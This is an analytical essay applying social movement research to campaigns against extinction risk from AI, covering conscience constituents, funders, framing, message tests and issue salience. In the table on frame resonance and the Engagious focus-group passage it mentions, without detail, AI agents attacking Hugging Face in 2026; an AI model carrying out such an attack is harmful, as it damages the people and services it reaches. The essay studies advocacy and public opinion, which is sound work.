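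Indignation, a belief that action can work and a shared identity are not measures of harm suffered, so in principle people can have all three about a danger that has not arrived. In practice, each is harder to develop about extinction risk. Indignation needs someone to blame, and *Action Tendencies and Characteristics of Environmental Risks* found that people react more aggressively to risks that humans cause, particularly a single human agent. This suits a campaign against a few named companies better than one against everyone's carbon emissions. People are less likely to believe that action can work if they think a rival country will carry on regardless. Becker and Tausch describe the relevant identity as identification with the disadvantaged group, and there is no such group in the case of human extinction. AI campaigners therefore have a good reason to want a nurses' union as a partner,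 since nurses already think of themselves as a group.

Much of this research is about people who are currently worse off than others, so the three predictors may work less well for a future risk than it suggests. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans allow for grievances about violated principles, which people can have without losing anything themselves. They add that people in a conflict of principle tend to protest to express their views, whereas people in a conflict of interests tend to protest to win a change. A campaign made up entirely of unharmed supporters might therefore find it easier to draw a crowd to a demonstration than to keep up pressure over a particular vote.

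### Harms that people expect

Later work on threat is closer to the case of AI. *The Role of Threat in Collective Action* (Almeida, 2019) separates grievances, which are problems people already have, from threats, which will make things worse unless people act. Some theorists it cites expect threats to mobilise more people than opportunities do, because they think people try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

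One of his examples is a wave of marches in the United States between February and May 2006 against a bill that would have increased criminal penalties for undocumented immigrants. People marched in hundreds of cities and towns, and some rallies reportedly drew up to a million people. The bill had not harmed anyone, because Congress had not passed it. But the marches tended to happen where activists had organised "freedom rides" for immigrants' rights in 2003. In a comparison of four poor cities in California's Central Valley, the ones that already had more activist groups kept protesting for much longer.

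These marches are good evidence that people will act on an expected harm, but weaker evidence that they will act on a disputed one. The bill had a text and a timetable, and immigrants could see that it was aimed at them without a scientist explaining the threat. The risk of extinction from AI has none of these features, although a particular bill or a planned data centre can give campaigners a timetable.

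### Organising before a trigger event

A trigger event is a sudden event, such as an accident or scandal, that draws wide attention to an issue. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* uses the 1979 accident to argue that people who want to influence policy after a visible but limited AI disaster should start influencing the media before it happens, perhaps with realistic fiction. The comparison of Chernobyl's effects also supports preparing early, but suggests putting more of the effort into organisation.

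A group can get a crowd onto Boston Common in two days only if it already has members and a telephone list. It also needs to be well known, since many opponents of the Three Mile Island restart had never heard of a group they could join. German campaigners had a decision pending at Wackersdorf and a party that had committed itself two years earlier. An AI group could prepare in the same way by drafting a bill and finding sponsors before anything goes wrong. It should also expect a postponement, and would do well to decide in advance what to demand next, because a company that suspended a project for a few weeks after an accident might calm people down as effectively as the Dutch government did.

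Movements usually find it easier to use an existing organisation than to build one. McAdam argues that the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 grew so quickly because the city's ministers told their congregations that staying off the buses was a Christian duty. He suspects that the standing of the person making an appeal matters more than its wording, but admits that hardly anyone has tested this. Polletta (2026) notes in *Three misconceptions about social change* that Rosa Parks, whose arrest set off the boycott, was a longtime activist.

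People do not strictly need prior organisation to mobilise. Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988) compared four protest groups that formed in response to the Three Mile Island accident, and in two of the communities recruitment was less likely to happen through established social networks. A severe enough shock close to home can apparently bring strangers together. Groups that organise in advance can also weaken before an accident happens. The Dutch movement lost most of its strength in the five years before Chernobyl, and an AI group that organised for an accident expected next year might have to survive for ten.

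Still, accidents that happen before anyone has organised can pass almost unnoticed. In the 1950s and 1960s there were major leaks at the Windscale reprocessing plant in Britain, a partial meltdown at an American fast-breeder reactor, and contamination of a huge area in the Urals. Koopmans and Duyvendak note that these accidents received little or no attention at the time. Secrecy was part of the reason, but there was also no mass movement against nuclear power to take up whatever news got out.

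## Who campaigns when there are no present victims?

Until the first serious accident, a movement against a future risk has to consist of people the risk has not yet harmed. People who were not themselves victims have built or paid for other movements, including the campaign against slavery. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) gave sociologists terms for such people, classifying them by what they contribute to an organisation and what they would gain if it won.

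| Term | Whom it covers | Example from the civil rights movement |
|---|---|---|
| Adherent | Anyone who believes in the movement's goals | A teacher in Chicago who disapproves of segregation |
| Constituent | Anyone who gives an organisation time, money or other resources | A donor to a civil rights group |
| Potential beneficiary | Anyone who would gain directly from success | A black Mississippian whom officials stop from voting |
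| Conscience constituent | A constituent who would not gain directly | A white Californian who helps register black voters |

Someone can benefit from a movement without supporting it, like a woman who disapproves of women's liberation but gets a better job because of it. Someone can also agree with a movement for years and do nothing, so much of an organisation's work is turning adherents (people who agree) into constituents (people who contribute).

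### What McCarthy and Zald predicted

McCarthy and Zald began with a problem raised by the economist Mancur Olson. If a campaign wins the vote for a group, everyone in the group can vote, including those who didn't campaign, so no individual has much selfish reason to help. McCarthy and Zald looked for part of the answer among people with money and free time. They argued that a movement can grow even if the people it serves have nothing to give, as long as enough well-off outsiders sympathise. Those with the most to spare are also the least likely to be unhappy with their own circumstances, so they are freer to worry about other people's.

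McCarthy and Zald expected support from conscience constituents to have drawbacks. Organisations with more money hire more professional staff. Supporters who never meet each other, and who know the organisation only through letters and the news, treat a donation like any other optional purchase. How much they give depends on things like the time of year and their mood, and the organisation has to spend more on publicity to keep them. McCarthy and Zald also call conscience constituents "fickle" because they tend to care about several causes at once.

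Local chapters can keep members through friendship. But a chapter that mixes outsiders with beneficiaries is likely to quarrel, and one made up only of outsiders will have trouble explaining whom it speaks for. William Gamson, however, compared a sample of American protest groups and found that a group's success depended little on whether its members were campaigning for themselves or for others. *Soc 924*, an annotated reading list on movement organisations from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes some of the 1977 hypotheses as "clearly wrong" and others as "quite useful".

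### Abolitionists, students and animals

The prediction that outsiders would be fickle drew on work by Marx and Useem, who studied the abolitionists, the civil rights movement and the movement to abolish untouchability in India. In all three, outsiders were more likely than insiders to work for other causes or to move between movements. But people can work for other causes without leaving a movement, as British abolitionists did. William Wilberforce argued in Parliament against the slave trade from 1789 until Parliament banned it in 1807. He also helped to found the charity that became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, while continuing to oppose slavery.

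The prediction about quarrels was more accurate. White colleagues in Massachusetts wanted Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, to tell audiences his story and leave the arguments to them. He later founded his own newspaper against their advice.

The most careful evidence about conscience constituents comes from Mississippi. In 1964 the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a black-led civil rights group, recruited more than 1,000 volunteers to register black voters and run temporary schools there. Most were white, privileged students from Northern colleges, according to a Publishers Weekly review of Doug McAdam's book on the project, *Freedom Summer*. Local segregationists murdered three participants within ten days.

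McAdam compared the application forms of 720 people who took part in Freedom Summer with those of 241 applicants, a quarter of the total, who withdrew. All of them had believed in the cause enough to apply for something dangerous. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work and had stronger ties to other participants. Since he studied only applicants, his comparison can't explain why millions of other sympathetic students never applied. It does suggest that once people are convinced, knowing others who are going helps them take part.

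Few of these volunteers were fickle. Those who went remained more politically active than those who withdrew, and the most active were the ones who kept in touch with each other. Those who went had also been more active beforehand, so the summer can't explain the whole difference. A passage reproduced in *Personal costs of activism* describes them nearly 25 years later, still faithful to their politics but increasingly isolated from the society around them. McCarthy and Zald would have expected people who had lived and worked together to be more loyal than people on a mailing list. Supporters' isolation from each other probably affects their loyalty more than having no personal stake does.

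Animal advocacy relies entirely on conscience constituents. This rules out quarrels between outsiders and beneficiaries, but it also means nobody can say with authority that the campaigners are wrong. The same is true of campaigns for people not yet born.

In solidarity campaigns the beneficiaries can act, and outsiders do best when they add to that action. California's farm workers ran their own union and asked shoppers across the United States to stop buying grapes, which required very little of each shopper. Marshall Ganz found that this union succeeded where a rival with more resources failed, and he credited its leaders' knowledge and motivation. A similar pattern appears in poorer countries. *Financing Empowerment* (Jalali 2013) tries to explain why many movements with generous foreign funding never drew the huge numbers of people that some movements with less money did.

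### Do funders tame movements?

Researchers have argued for decades about how outside money affects a movement's aims. Jenkins and Eckert (1986) extended McAdam's data on the civil rights movement and found that wealthy donors gave mostly to moderate groups. Donors may have picked groups that were already moderate, or groups may have become moderate to please donors.

Some evidence favours the first explanation. Haines (1984) found that moderate civil rights groups raised more money from outsiders as other groups became more radical, which suggests that donors were reacting to the movement and choosing the part of it they found acceptable. The Rockefeller Archive Center shows that the Ford Foundation's grants in the late 1960s went mainly to established organisations working in education and law. Ford also funded the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), which had a more militant reputation.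 But HistPhil's *Movement Capture and the Long Arc of the Black Freedom Struggle* (2020) cites the historian Karen Ferguson's finding that Ford and CORE shared a moderate liberal outlook, so Ford had less need to moderate CORE than critics assumed.

The best evidence for the second explanation comes from an older case. Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, asks why the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) became famous for fighting segregated schools when its first priority had been to stop lynching. She read its board minutes from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often each subject came up, then compared the NAACP's archive with that of its largest donor, the Garland Fund. By 1925 the NAACP was desperately short of money, and no other large donor was interested in lynching. The fund offered the NAACP its largest grant to date, for work on education, and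 set up a joint committee in which the fund had more say than the NAACP.

Francis calls this movement capture. She thinks it is most likely when an organisation is young, has few possible donors or is close to running out of money. The letters and minutes she uses show pressure from funders much more directly than grant totals can, but they are weaker evidence of what the NAACP would have done with unconditional funding. A federal bill against lynching had failed in the Senate in 1922, which gave the NAACP's leaders another reason to try something else. The education campaign led to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools, so a captured movement can still win a great deal, though perhaps not what its members most wanted.

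Campaign groups can seldom realistically refuse outside money. Walker (1983) surveyed 564 American associations concerned with national policy and found that their founding and survival depended even more on money from outside the membership than on attracting members. For campaigns about AI, Francis's conditions are therefore more useful than a general suspicion of donors. The groups are young, and probably few large donors take extinction seriously, so a group's agenda could change substantially if one donor changed their mind.

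### Is someone who fears extinction acting for others?

Laiba Rehman, a student at the University of Leicester, believes AI could cause human extinction within two years. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* reports that she has put her astrophysics degree on hold and volunteers for PauseAI. If she is right about the danger, she is a potential beneficiary in McCarthy and Zald's sense, just as black Mississippians were in the civil rights campaigns of 1964. A retired volunteer at the same protest who expects the catastrophe in 2090, and does not expect to live that long, is a conscience constituent.

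Whether a volunteer counts as a beneficiary depends on when the harm would occur, which nobody knows. McCarthy and Zald defined beneficiaries by what people would actually gain, so a volunteer can be wrong about whether she is one. But she keeps campaigning because of what she believes. If 2029 arrives and nothing has happened, volunteers who joined because they expected to be dead by then may leave, while those acting for later generations will have less reason to.

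Even people who expect AI to kill them have little selfish reason to volunteer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign of 10,000 people would cut everyone's chance of dying from AI by one percentage point. If each volunteer contributes equally, one person's effort reduces her own risk by one in a million, about the risk of dying on a 200-mile drive. That benefit is too small to explain why someone would give up a degree to campaign. Rehman told Huck that she cries about extinction because she loves everyone and doesn't want the world to end. She sounds much more like a conscience constituent than a person protecting herself.

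The school pupils who went on strike over climate change from 2018 presented themselves as future victims, since they would still be alive when the worst warming came and many of the politicians would not. Greta Thunberg, who started the strikes at 15, told a United Nations conference that adults were stealing their children's future. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court accepted a version of this argument from young complainants. It ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions to later years and so threatened their future freedom.

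Pupils were also an easily recognised group who saw each other every day and mostly could not vote. Young people worried about AI can make the same claim to special standing only if the danger is fairly distant. Extinction in two years would kill pensioners and pupils together. The young would lose more years of life, but that difference of degree would not give them a special right to complain.

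### Who joins protests about AI?

Reporters covering these protests describe a narrow group of people. In March 2026, a march called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes them as mostly men, nearly all white and very earnest, with signs that outsiders would struggle to understand. A PauseAI rally in Berlin that September was one of the first of its kind in Germany, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026). One of its activists, Benjamin Schmidt, 30, had given up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign.

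Schmidt and Rehman both came from science and interrupted their studies. They may be unusual, since journalists look for striking stories, but McCarthy and Zald predicted that students and professionals would find it easiest to turn up because they control their own time. Schmidt had studied computer science and was impressed by AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Unlike most people, he could judge for himself how fast AI was improving.

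His account also helps explain why so many worried people don't campaign. For years he thought a superior machine was possible but at least 50 years away, and assumed that if anyone was foolish enough to build one, other people would deal with it. This is an example of Olson's problem. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains extinction risk to the public, told Transformer that the task is "persuading people that they can make a difference", and that persuading them superintelligence is bad matters less.

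Polls also exaggerate the number of adherents. Many people dislike AI, but a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic found that every demographic group put existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Someone who worries about jobs or deepfakes agrees with part of what the campaigners say and may never have considered the rest. Such a person has little reason to march for a demand that companies promise to pause if all their rivals do.

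If people turn up because they know others who are going, as the Mississippi findings suggest, a group of male technologists will mostly attract more male technologists. Seismic found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men, so the movement is missing many of its most likely recruits. PauseAI's local groups give newcomers a chance to make friends, but the tens of thousands of people who have written to politicians with ControlAI's help may never meet another supporter. McCarthy and Zald would expect these people's interest to come and go with the news.

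Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, wants campaigners to start with the people AI is already harming, because they "are going to fight the hardest". That prediction is doubtful as a general rule, since badly treated people often don't mobilise and the Mississippi volunteers risked their lives for strangers. But recruiting people who have lost work to AI would give the movement beneficiaries who can speak for themselves. It would also create the tension McCarthy and Zald predicted, because a graduate who wants a job and a volunteer who expects extinction may disagree about which bill to support.

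### The charge that the movement is manufactured

Opponents say donors created the alarm. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed warnings about AI as propaganda paid for by "unaccountable dark money". Eastman (2026) makes the accusation in the headline, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, and puts the word "protests" in quotation marks. The accusation has some basis, because effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation, directed a lot of money and talent into early AI safety research, and the two still share donors.

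McCarthy and Zald partly support the critics, since they thought organisations could define and even create grievances. But organisations can also create a campaign about a real problem, as their main example shows. American trade unions organised groups of elderly people to lobby for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, after the American Medical Association had said that the elderly weren't complaining. Although the unions created the lobby, old people's medical bills were real. Similarly, we can't tell whether AI is dangerous from who funds a campaign about it.

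Social movement research can tell us whether the participation is genuine. The sociologist Edward Walker has studied American firms that companies hire to produce public support by mailing and telephoning people to get them to contact politicians. People who interrupt their degrees to volunteer don't fit that description well. The protests are also small, which counts against the charge that donors bought a mass movement. Campaigners often add that the AI industry spends far more. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising over $75 million and claims $140 million. The complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't answer the critics.

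Francis's accusation, that sincere activists can end up working on whatever their donors prefer, is harder to answer. Outsiders could check it by comparing the dates of large grants with changes in a group's demands, as she did for the NAACP, but only if the group publishes who funds it and on what conditions.

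## Can a future risk be presented as an injustice?

Even a campaign that publishes every donation has to persuade people that something is wrong and that they should do something about it. Gamson (1992), in *Talking Politics*, examined how working people talked about four public issues, including nuclear power. He was looking for the three components of what he called a collective action frame:

- injustice, meaning moral indignation at the people who helped to bring about some harm;
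- agency, the belief that "we" can change the situation by acting together;
- identity, a sense of who "we" are, usually in opposition to a "they" with different interests or values.

Gamson argued that if a movement has no opponent, its target will probably remain an abstraction, like hunger or disease. In *Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action*, van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears pooled 182 studies and identified three predictors of individual action, which closely match Gamson's components.

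Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, say that campaigners have to diagnose a problem, propose a remedy and give people a reason to join in. People who agree about the problem can still disagree about who or what is to blame. American disarmament groups in the 1980s argued bitterly about whether the nuclear threat came from the defence industry, capitalism, runaway technology, a decline in morality or one of the superpowers. In a later study, Dutch farmers blamed the European Union for their troubles but were angry with their own government.

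Gamson claimed that every collective action frame is an injustice frame. Benford and Snow found little support for this, because many religious and self-help movements don't use one. But they found injustice frames in nearly all movements for political or economic change, and a campaign to halt AI development is such a movement.

Vague framing also seems to make a campaign less likely to succeed. In a study of fifteen organisations that campaigned for homeless people, researchers found that a clear diagnosis and remedy mattered most to whether an organisation reached its goals. An organisation with a clear frame might ask service providers to improve conditions in shelters, while one with a vague frame would blame "the government" for "homelessness".

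### Extinction risk and the conditions for resonance

Benford and Snow list six conditions that help a frame resonate. Extinction risk from AI meets some of them well and others poorly.

| Condition | What it requires | Extinction risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Campaigners' claims and actions fit together | Mostly met by protesters, but not by company heads who give the same warning and carry on building |
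| Evidence | People can point to something in the world as a sign of the problem | Weak until recently, stronger since AI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026 |
| Credible speakers | The people giving the warning have status and knowledge | Met, for audiences that trust scientists and executives |
| Centrality | The frame concerns something people value highly | Met, since people care about staying alive and about their children |
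| Fit with experience | The frame matches people's everyday lives | Not met, since most people know AI as a useful product |
| Fit with familiar stories | The frame matches stories the culture already tells | Met by decades of films about hostile machines, which also make the danger easy to dismiss as fiction |

Campaigners have relied heavily on credible speakers, as the disarmament movement did when it put a retired admiral on its platforms. The research firm Engagious tested how far this approach works with AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the researchers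 instead told participants about the Hugging Face attack. Most had never heard of it, and after hearing about it they no longer found catastrophe implausible.

The incident may not fully explain the result. The August script also included an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument about AI making people "dumber". Engagious published no sample size or percentages and did not name a client. Still, Benford and Snow would expect this result if evidence can persuade people who distrust the speakers.

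Poor fit with everyday experience is harder to fix, but Gamson gives a reason to think it can change. His team had chosen its four issues partly because some seemed remote or technical and others didn't, but he later decided that those labels were the researchers' own judgments. He thought an issue that seems remote can come to feel close to someone with a vivid imagination or a convincing explanation.

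An experiment for an honours thesis supports him. The researchers gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition. Some read about a single victim and others read statistics on the scale of the problem. All the stories raised concern, but those about one victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one not taken from the news. So an imaginary future victim can move people at least as much as a real one. But the researchers measured only concern, and a nerve agent leaves survivors who can describe what happened.

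A campaign also doesn't always need a victim to win a law. San Francisco banned facial recognition in May 2019, eight months before Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams, although Waging Nonviolence credits his arrest with forcing that ban and those in other cities.

Campaigners also have to give people a reason to act. Benford found that the more disarmament activists talked about how terrible and how near nuclear war was, the less they believed they could prevent it. They made up for this by talking about duty, so that people would act whether or not they expected to succeed. Someone who warns that AI will kill everyone within two years similarly risks persuading listeners that it's too late to act.

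Benford and Snow offer most of their conditions as hypotheses, and they note that hardly anyone had studied frames that failed. Koopmans and Duyvendak's work on nuclear power suggests that a frame may seem to resonate because its movement is already winning.

### A risk imposed without consent

Much talk of extinction blames the machine, and it is hard to stay morally indignant at software. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to stress that people design and run AI, so that the public can see how people might change it. The advice concerns bias and social justice, but it applies at least as well to extinction, because identifiable people are taking the risk now even though the harm lies in the future.

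A man who drives home drunk wrongs the other people on the road even if he hits nobody. Campaigners can make a similar accusation against AI companies:

1. A few companies are trying to build systems that nobody may be able to control.
2. Many experts, including some who run those companies, think such systems could kill everyone.
3. The people exposed to this risk have not agreed to it and cannot opt out.
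4. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their agreement, whether or not they die.

If all four statements are true, people alive today are already being wronged. The accusation also has the other components Gamson looked for. "They" are the companies, "we" are everybody else, and the public can act together by demanding that governments refuse permission. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, makes the complaint more broadly: "Decisions that bind everyone must be made with everyone in the room." A Change.org petition, *Sign if you agree protect people not Big Tech’s profits* (2026), draws on a similar idea to demand that humans stay in charge and companies be accountable. None of its five headline demands mentions extinction.

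One objection is that people impose risks on one another all the time without asking, as every sober driver does. The usual defence of driving is that motorists impose roughly equal risks on each other and nearly everyone benefits from the roads. AI companies can use part of that defence, since many people enjoy their products and might benefit from new medicines. But they can't claim that the risks are roughly equal, because the public cannot endanger the companies in return.

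Another objection is that people have consented to the risk, since elected governments allow AI development and hundreds of millions of people choose to use AI. But using a chatbot is poor evidence that someone accepts a risk of extinction, especially if avoiding AI is hard. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 70 percent of British adults think avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible. A government's permission is better evidence, but voters in one country can't consent for people in another.

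The second statement is the weakest part of the argument. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists did not wrong them by switching it on, because the fear had no good basis. The argument from consent therefore still relies on experts, but listeners have to accept only that the chance of disaster is too large to ignore, which is easier than believing that disaster will come.

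The accusation is strongest against executives who have themselves warned of the danger. If they believe the warning, they are knowingly risking other people's lives, which would be reckless even if the danger turned out to be imaginary. If they don't believe it, they have frightened the public for no good reason. Engagious used the executives' words only as evidence that the danger was real. A script that used them as evidence of recklessness might work better with conservatives, who did not trust the executives.

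The argument that people were never asked is a problem for campaigners who want a permanent ban, because people might say yes if they were asked. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, based on a YouGov survey of 2,911 British adults and five focus groups, concludes that the country "isn't asking anyone to stop". A referendum vote in favour of advanced AI would answer much of the complaint about consent without making the technology any safer.

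### Concern, willingness and action

Most tests of messages about AI have measured how worried people are or whether they say they would act. But people who worry about a danger may not be willing to act, and those who say they would act may not do so.

The largest set of experiments, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi, measured concern among 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments tested critics' long-standing complaint that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that warnings about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence against that complaint, but it doesn't show whether anyone would join a campaign.

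Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025 to find which messages would make people most willing to sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

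Of the six themes, jobs performed best overall, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that it was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

This method forces people to choose between messages, so it gives a clear ranking but doesn't measure how much any message achieves. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages could give the same answers as someone who would never sign anything. Three messages are also a small sample of what people might say about a theme, and a single unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average.

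Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result for extinction by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond badly to dangers outside their experience. Their experiment didn't test any of these explanations. They also discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and moved public opinion. They argue that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. But many viewers in 1983 were too young to remember the war, so pictures must explain part of the film's effect.

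In a March 2026 trial, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

Extinction's score of 14 does not mean that it moved 14 percent of people, or that it was a seventh as persuasive in every sense. Suppose the index measures how far each topic raised willingness above that of a comparison group, with the best topic set to 100. To use invented numbers, if environmental harms raised willingness by 20 percentage points, extinction raised it by 2.8. If environmental harms raised it by only 2 points, extinction raised it by 0.28, and the gap between the best and worst topics is less than 2 points.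 Both results would appear on the index as 100 and 14, but only the first would be a strong reason to change a campaign.

More than a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is an action, though an easy one. The overall figure doesn't show whether people who had read about extinction signed less often than the rest. The petition asked for regulation in general, and a demand for a global pause might have appealed to different people.

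Extinction did badly as a theme in both the American and British tests, but neither test can confirm the other's winner, because Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include an environmental theme. Both tests come from organisations that want more public pressure on AI. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their paper's aim is to find ways of mobilising people. In a proposal on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, Social Change Lab listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors. These interests don't obviously favour any topic, except perhaps the environment. Social Change Lab also acknowledged in the proposal that messages which work in a controlled setting may fail outside it.

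*Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a trial on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities, run with help from Extinction Rebellion's British branch. People had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent instructions and pictures of local floods worked better, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. If people can be so wrong about the tone that moves them, they may be wrong about the topic too. But floods are a harm people can see, so the trial doesn't particularly support leading with extinction.

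### Whether to lead with present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, and let the resulting pressure produce rules that also reduce the larger risks. Engagious recommends a similar order within a single message, starting with current problems and moving to the Hugging Face attack, then catastrophe, then specific laws. Benford and Snow cite a hypothesis that offers some support for this approach. Gerhards and Rucht proposed that a frame covering more problems can reach more groups if people can see how the problems are connected. Transformer credits the climate movement with doing this by linking traffic pollution to long-term warming.

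The founder's essay cites a British precedent. After Molly Russell died in 2017, aged 14, her father campaigned about the harmful material Instagram had shown her. His campaign contributed to the Online Safety Act, which gave a regulator powers over online platforms that extend far beyond that problem. The essay concedes that nobody has proved that campaigning about a narrow harm can lead in the same way to controls on the most advanced AI.

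PauseAI had less success. One of its organisers had expected people who joined over other issues to come to care about extinction, much as people who turn vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. PauseAI got its material into Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, but gained no recruits that the organiser could see. Campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The organiser now thinks PauseAI should put extinction at the front of everything it does and use current events as occasions to talk about it. When Google DeepMind broke a safety commitment, for example, PauseAI protested and explained in its speeches why the commitment had mattered.

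That is one organiser's account of a few attempts. Artists may have been a poor choice because they objected to the use of their work, and a pause on future systems would not have paid them for it. A better test would follow people who joined over jobs or data centres and ask them a year later what they wanted.

Campaigners who succeed in recruiting supporters could still end up with a movement that has different goals from theirs. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that most political support for regulating AI does not come from the arguments about safety. Benford and Snow write that when a movement takes on new issues, its members can fight over ideological purity and over who owns which cause. In the American labour movement of the 1860s to 1880s, members extended the frame themselves, in directions their leaders disliked.

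Whether a campaign needs its recruits to believe in a future risk depends largely on the remedy it seeks. Benford and Snow report that the diagnosis of a problem tends to limit the solutions that seem reasonable. A law that keeps children away from AI companions could fully satisfy parents alarmed by them without affecting the race to superintelligence. Incident reporting and independent testing, however, help with both present and future harms. People in the Engagious groups supported six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for measures like these doesn't need its recruits to believe in extinction. A global pause would deprive people of useful products and perhaps some economic growth, and someone who thinks the danger imaginary would seem to have little reason to keep supporting it once those losses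 became clear.

The argument about consent might connect the two kinds of complaint better than a list of harms does. A mother who objects to a company trying out a chatbot on her child already thinks the company had no right to decide for her. She could object to a company risking everyone's lives for the same reason, but someone would still have to convince her that the company is doing so.

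## Do technical complexity and low salience keep the public out?

Issue salience is how much weight people give an issue when they vote or act, as distinct from what they think about it. Someone can agree that AI companies have no right to risk her life and still choose a senator based on grocery prices. In the autumn of 2026, most Americans were worried about AI, but very few put it first when they voted. This is a problem for campaigners because companies tend to do best on technical questions that few voters follow.

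### How to measure salience

Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Gallup (2026) lets them answer in their own words, so the question doesn't remind them of any particular issue. But AI can fall down the list during a war or a jump in food prices even if nobody has become less worried about it. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued in 2005 that the question also fails to separate how much people care about an issue from how badly they think things are going.

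Another measure of salience is an issue's effect on vote choice. When pollsters ask voters what decided their vote, a woman who has voted Democratic for thirty years may name data centres even though the issue didn't change her vote. Researchers get a better estimate by showing people pairs of invented candidates whose positions vary at random, then calculating how much each position affects which candidate people choose.

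The strictest measure of how much people care about an issue is how much time, money or convenience they give up for it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38 percent of American adults, roughly 100 million people, were very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but the Stop the AI Race march six months earlier had drawn at most a couple of hundred people. Turnout probably understates how much people care, though. Many opponents of the Three Mile Island restart stayed at home because they didn't know of a group to join.

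### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper explains why low salience helps companies. He studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one firm buys another against its managers' wishes. The rules affect who controls a country's largest companies, yet few voters have a view on them. He found that managers generally got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in government.

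Managers know more about the subject than ministers or journalists do, and politicians who would win no votes by studying it have little reason to check what managers tell them. Lobbyists can then settle the details with officials in working groups that newspapers seldom cover. Once the public pays attention, a politician can gain by opposing the managers, and their expertise gives them less influence. Executive pay also raises technical questions, but it makes voters angry, and Culpepper found that managers had much less control over what governments did about it. So complexity alone doesn't keep the public out, but it benefits companies when the public is also paying little attention.

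Part of AI policy became a public issue in 2026. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories in November's elections. Culpepper would expect money to buy less when voters are paying attention, but Democrats won control of Congress in the same elections, and some of the candidates these groups backed would have lost anyway. Voters were also mostly angry about data centres, while companies and specialists still do most of the arguing about how to test a new model and who should see the results.

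### When policy follows opinion

Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) and found that opinion affected policy about three-quarters of the time, and more strongly on salient issues. He later argued, in *Why Estimates of the Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy Are Too High* (2006), that such figures were inflated because researchers can only study issues that pollsters have asked about, and pollsters prefer issues the public already cares about. On many ordinary bills, the public has hardly any opinion for legislators to follow.

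In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion on 39 policies with the law in each American state. The law matched the majority's view only about half the time, but more often on salient issues and when the majority was large. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 possible policy changes and found that average citizens had almost no influence once they accounted for the views of rich people and organised interests. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most policies, which makes it hard to tell whose views prevailed.

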